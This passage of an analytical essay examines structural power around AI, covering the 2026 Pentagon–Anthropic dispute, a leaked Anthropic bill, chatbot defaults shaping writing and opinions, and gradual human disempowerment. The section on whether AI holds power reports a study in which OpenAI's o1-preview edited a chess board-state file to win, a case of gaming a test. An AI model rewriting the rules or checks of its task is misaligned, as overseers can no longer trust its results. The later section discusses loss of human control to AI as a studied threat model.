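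After Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Hegseth's order went much further than cancelling a contract, because it restricted companies that had no part in the dispute.

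The contractors had more freedom to work with Anthropic than Hegseth's order implied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers thought the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

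Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning, which resembles the theorists' argument about intention. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for models it had already delivered. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones. Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Like Peter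 Morriss, the majority treated power as a capacity. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's view of power is reasonable, but it makes a very broad legal test, since any company that updates its software has a similar capacity. Anthropic made much the same complaint when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

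The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues instead that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to the public. That is a good argument against letting a supplier decide what an army may do, but Anthropic had no such veto as long as the Pentagon could use another company's model.

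In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved to other models. The Korean news site iNews24 added that the Pentagon had meant to finish the switch by the end of August but took longer because so many of its systems contained Claude. The lawsuit was still before the appeals court in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

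### Who won?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon got the wording it wanted from other suppliers, but lost a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". On the whole this supports Bosoer, because a government overrode a leading AI company's terms within months.

Much of Hegseth's power over Anthropic came from the options that its competitors gave him. OpenAI signed a contract for all lawful purposes within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, while keeping its own safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If their employers had insisted on the same two restrictions as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had to accept them, go without the leading models or try to compel a company to cooperate.

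The outcome does not refute Rikap either. Her argument concerns the companies that own the clouds, whereas Anthropic sells a model that has close substitutes. According to the Common Wealth paper, the US Air Force's satellite control system runs on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Anthropic's model, and it has not tried to remove Amazon.

The coalition view helps explain why the quarrel never became a complete break. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, and that the government was discussing work on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had resolved its problems with the administration, and a senior Pentagon official publicly contradicted him (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*, 2026). But the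 same might happen in any large government whose departments want different things.

Foreigners may care less about which of the three views is right. Common Wealth cites Microsoft's suspension of an email account belonging to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft has said it never stopped serving the court as a whole. The effect on the prosecutor was the same whether he blamed Microsoft or the US government. As with SWIFT, a government used its authority over a company to reach someone outside its territory.

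### A bill that a company wrote

Companies can also try to change the law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web that month, describes the bill. Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

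The bill was an attempt to use meta-power, since it would have changed the rules for Anthropic's competitors and state legislatures. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic has meta-power. In Görlach and Motz's model, a committee has a power of 0 if legislators can freely amend the bills it must send them. Anthropic was in a weaker position than that committee because it needed a member of Congress to introduce the bill.

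But the model leaves out expertise. Legislators who know little about a subject may adopt a company's draft because they have no other. Common Wealth says that IBM, Pfizer and Microsoft originally drafted TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property.

This kind of influence is easy to exaggerate. Common Wealth also infers that the companies influenced President Biden's 2023 order on AI, because the order mainly regulated harmful uses, as they had wanted, and did not make them disclose their training data. Inferring influence from the result alone is the benefit fallacy, since Biden's officials may have had their own reasons. Anthropic's bill allows a better test, because researchers already know what the company asked for and can compare it with whatever Congress eventually passes.

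### Could an AI system hold the power?

So far the AI systems have been things that companies and governments fought over. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced systems have become centres of power themselves, and should count as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and enterprises. They argue that AI systems limit people's choices much as institutions do, because the systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and coordinate logistics with very little human involvement. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or persons.

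These examples show that AI systems have large effects, but the power may still belong to someone else. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans can change the model's criteria, overrule its decisions or replace it. An applicant the model rejects is therefore subject to the bank's power.

The argument that an AI system holds structural power gets stronger as the system becomes harder to replace. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, even though the president backed the removal and other suppliers were ready. If a bank's staff had forgotten how to judge loans, their right to overrule an AI model might be of little use, like Iran's right to expel the oil companies in 1951.

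An AI system would most clearly hold power of its own if it deliberately changed the rules that others had to follow. Something like this happened on a very small scale when Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told AI models to win against a strong chess program (*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions, which gave it a winning position. This fits Krasner's distinction between changing a game and winning within it almost literally. But the experimenters had left the file open to editing, and nobody else depended on it. An AI system that rewrote a marketplace's fees in the same way would hold power over the sellers, but no such case has been published.

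### Defaults that nobody aimed at anyone

AI systems can also steer people without trying to change any rules. The simulated assistants that boxed in a bystander did not have that goal, and most of a chatbot's habits of speech don't serve it either. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers. After the release of ChatGPT, words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common, which probably nobody at OpenAI wanted. The paper estimates that at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024 were written with the help of AI.

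Defaults in AI systems may influence people's opinions as well as their choice of words. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. This affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Because the researchers chose the slant deliberately, the experiment shows that such a default can change people's opinions, but not how often ordinary products do so.

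This is nonintentional power, and it mostly belongs to the developer, which could retrain the model or change its instructions. The model did not choose its defaults. The developer of an open-weight model has less of this power after release, because it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. A behavior that spreads through thousands of those copies comes closer to governance, since no one developer or user can correct it everywhere.

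### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI systems filled most of these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests. A company that kept its human staff out of kindness might lose its business to competitors that used AI.

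Losses in one area could cause losses in another. People who earned less would have less influence over politics, and a government that needed them less might do less to protect their incomes. This could happen without anyone intending it, through ordinary decisions to buy a cheaper service.

Oil provides a rough test of part of the argument, because a government that lives on oil revenue also needs less from its taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. The precedent is therefore disputed, and it is incomplete because a government that no longer needs taxpayers still needs soldiers and officials.

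Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the paper in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to gain far greater power over everyone else.

Obedient AI systems may not be enough to prevent outcomes that nobody wants. Suppose every company owner has a perfectly loyal AI adviser. Each adviser might correctly recommend replacing the staff because competitors are about to do the same, and all the owners might dislike the society that results. The developers in the worked example were stuck with their protocol for a similar reason. However, loyal advisers might also help the owners negotiate a joint agreement, which the developers could not do.

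Greenblatt's objection also affects who would hold this power. If AI systems still obeyed their owners after everyone else had lost influence, the owners would have power in Guzzini's sense, and others could hold them responsible. If competition left even the owners unable to change course, the result would be what Guzzini calls governance.

The table matches the cases to Guzzini's three meanings.

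| Case | Meaning of structural power | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's rule for AI contracts and his order to contractors | Indirect institutional power, held by the government | Observed, though the courts disagree about its limits |
| Anthropic's bill | Indirect institutional power, if it succeeds | Attempt observed, result unknown |
| An AI system that changes rules on purpose | Indirect institutional power, held by the system | Observed in a chess test, conjecture for markets and governments |
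| A chatbot's defaults | Nonintentional power, held mainly by the developer | Observed for vocabulary, and for opinions in an experiment |
| Gradual disempowerment | Impersonal power, or governance, unless the owners keep control | Spread of AI observed, loss of human control conjecture |

Researchers could look for early signs of gradual disempowerment by recording how long an institution takes to stop using an AI system when it wants to. The Pentagon had other models to move to, so its seven months mostly measure its dependence on Claude. The time an institution needed to return the same work to people would better indicate its dependence on AI in general.
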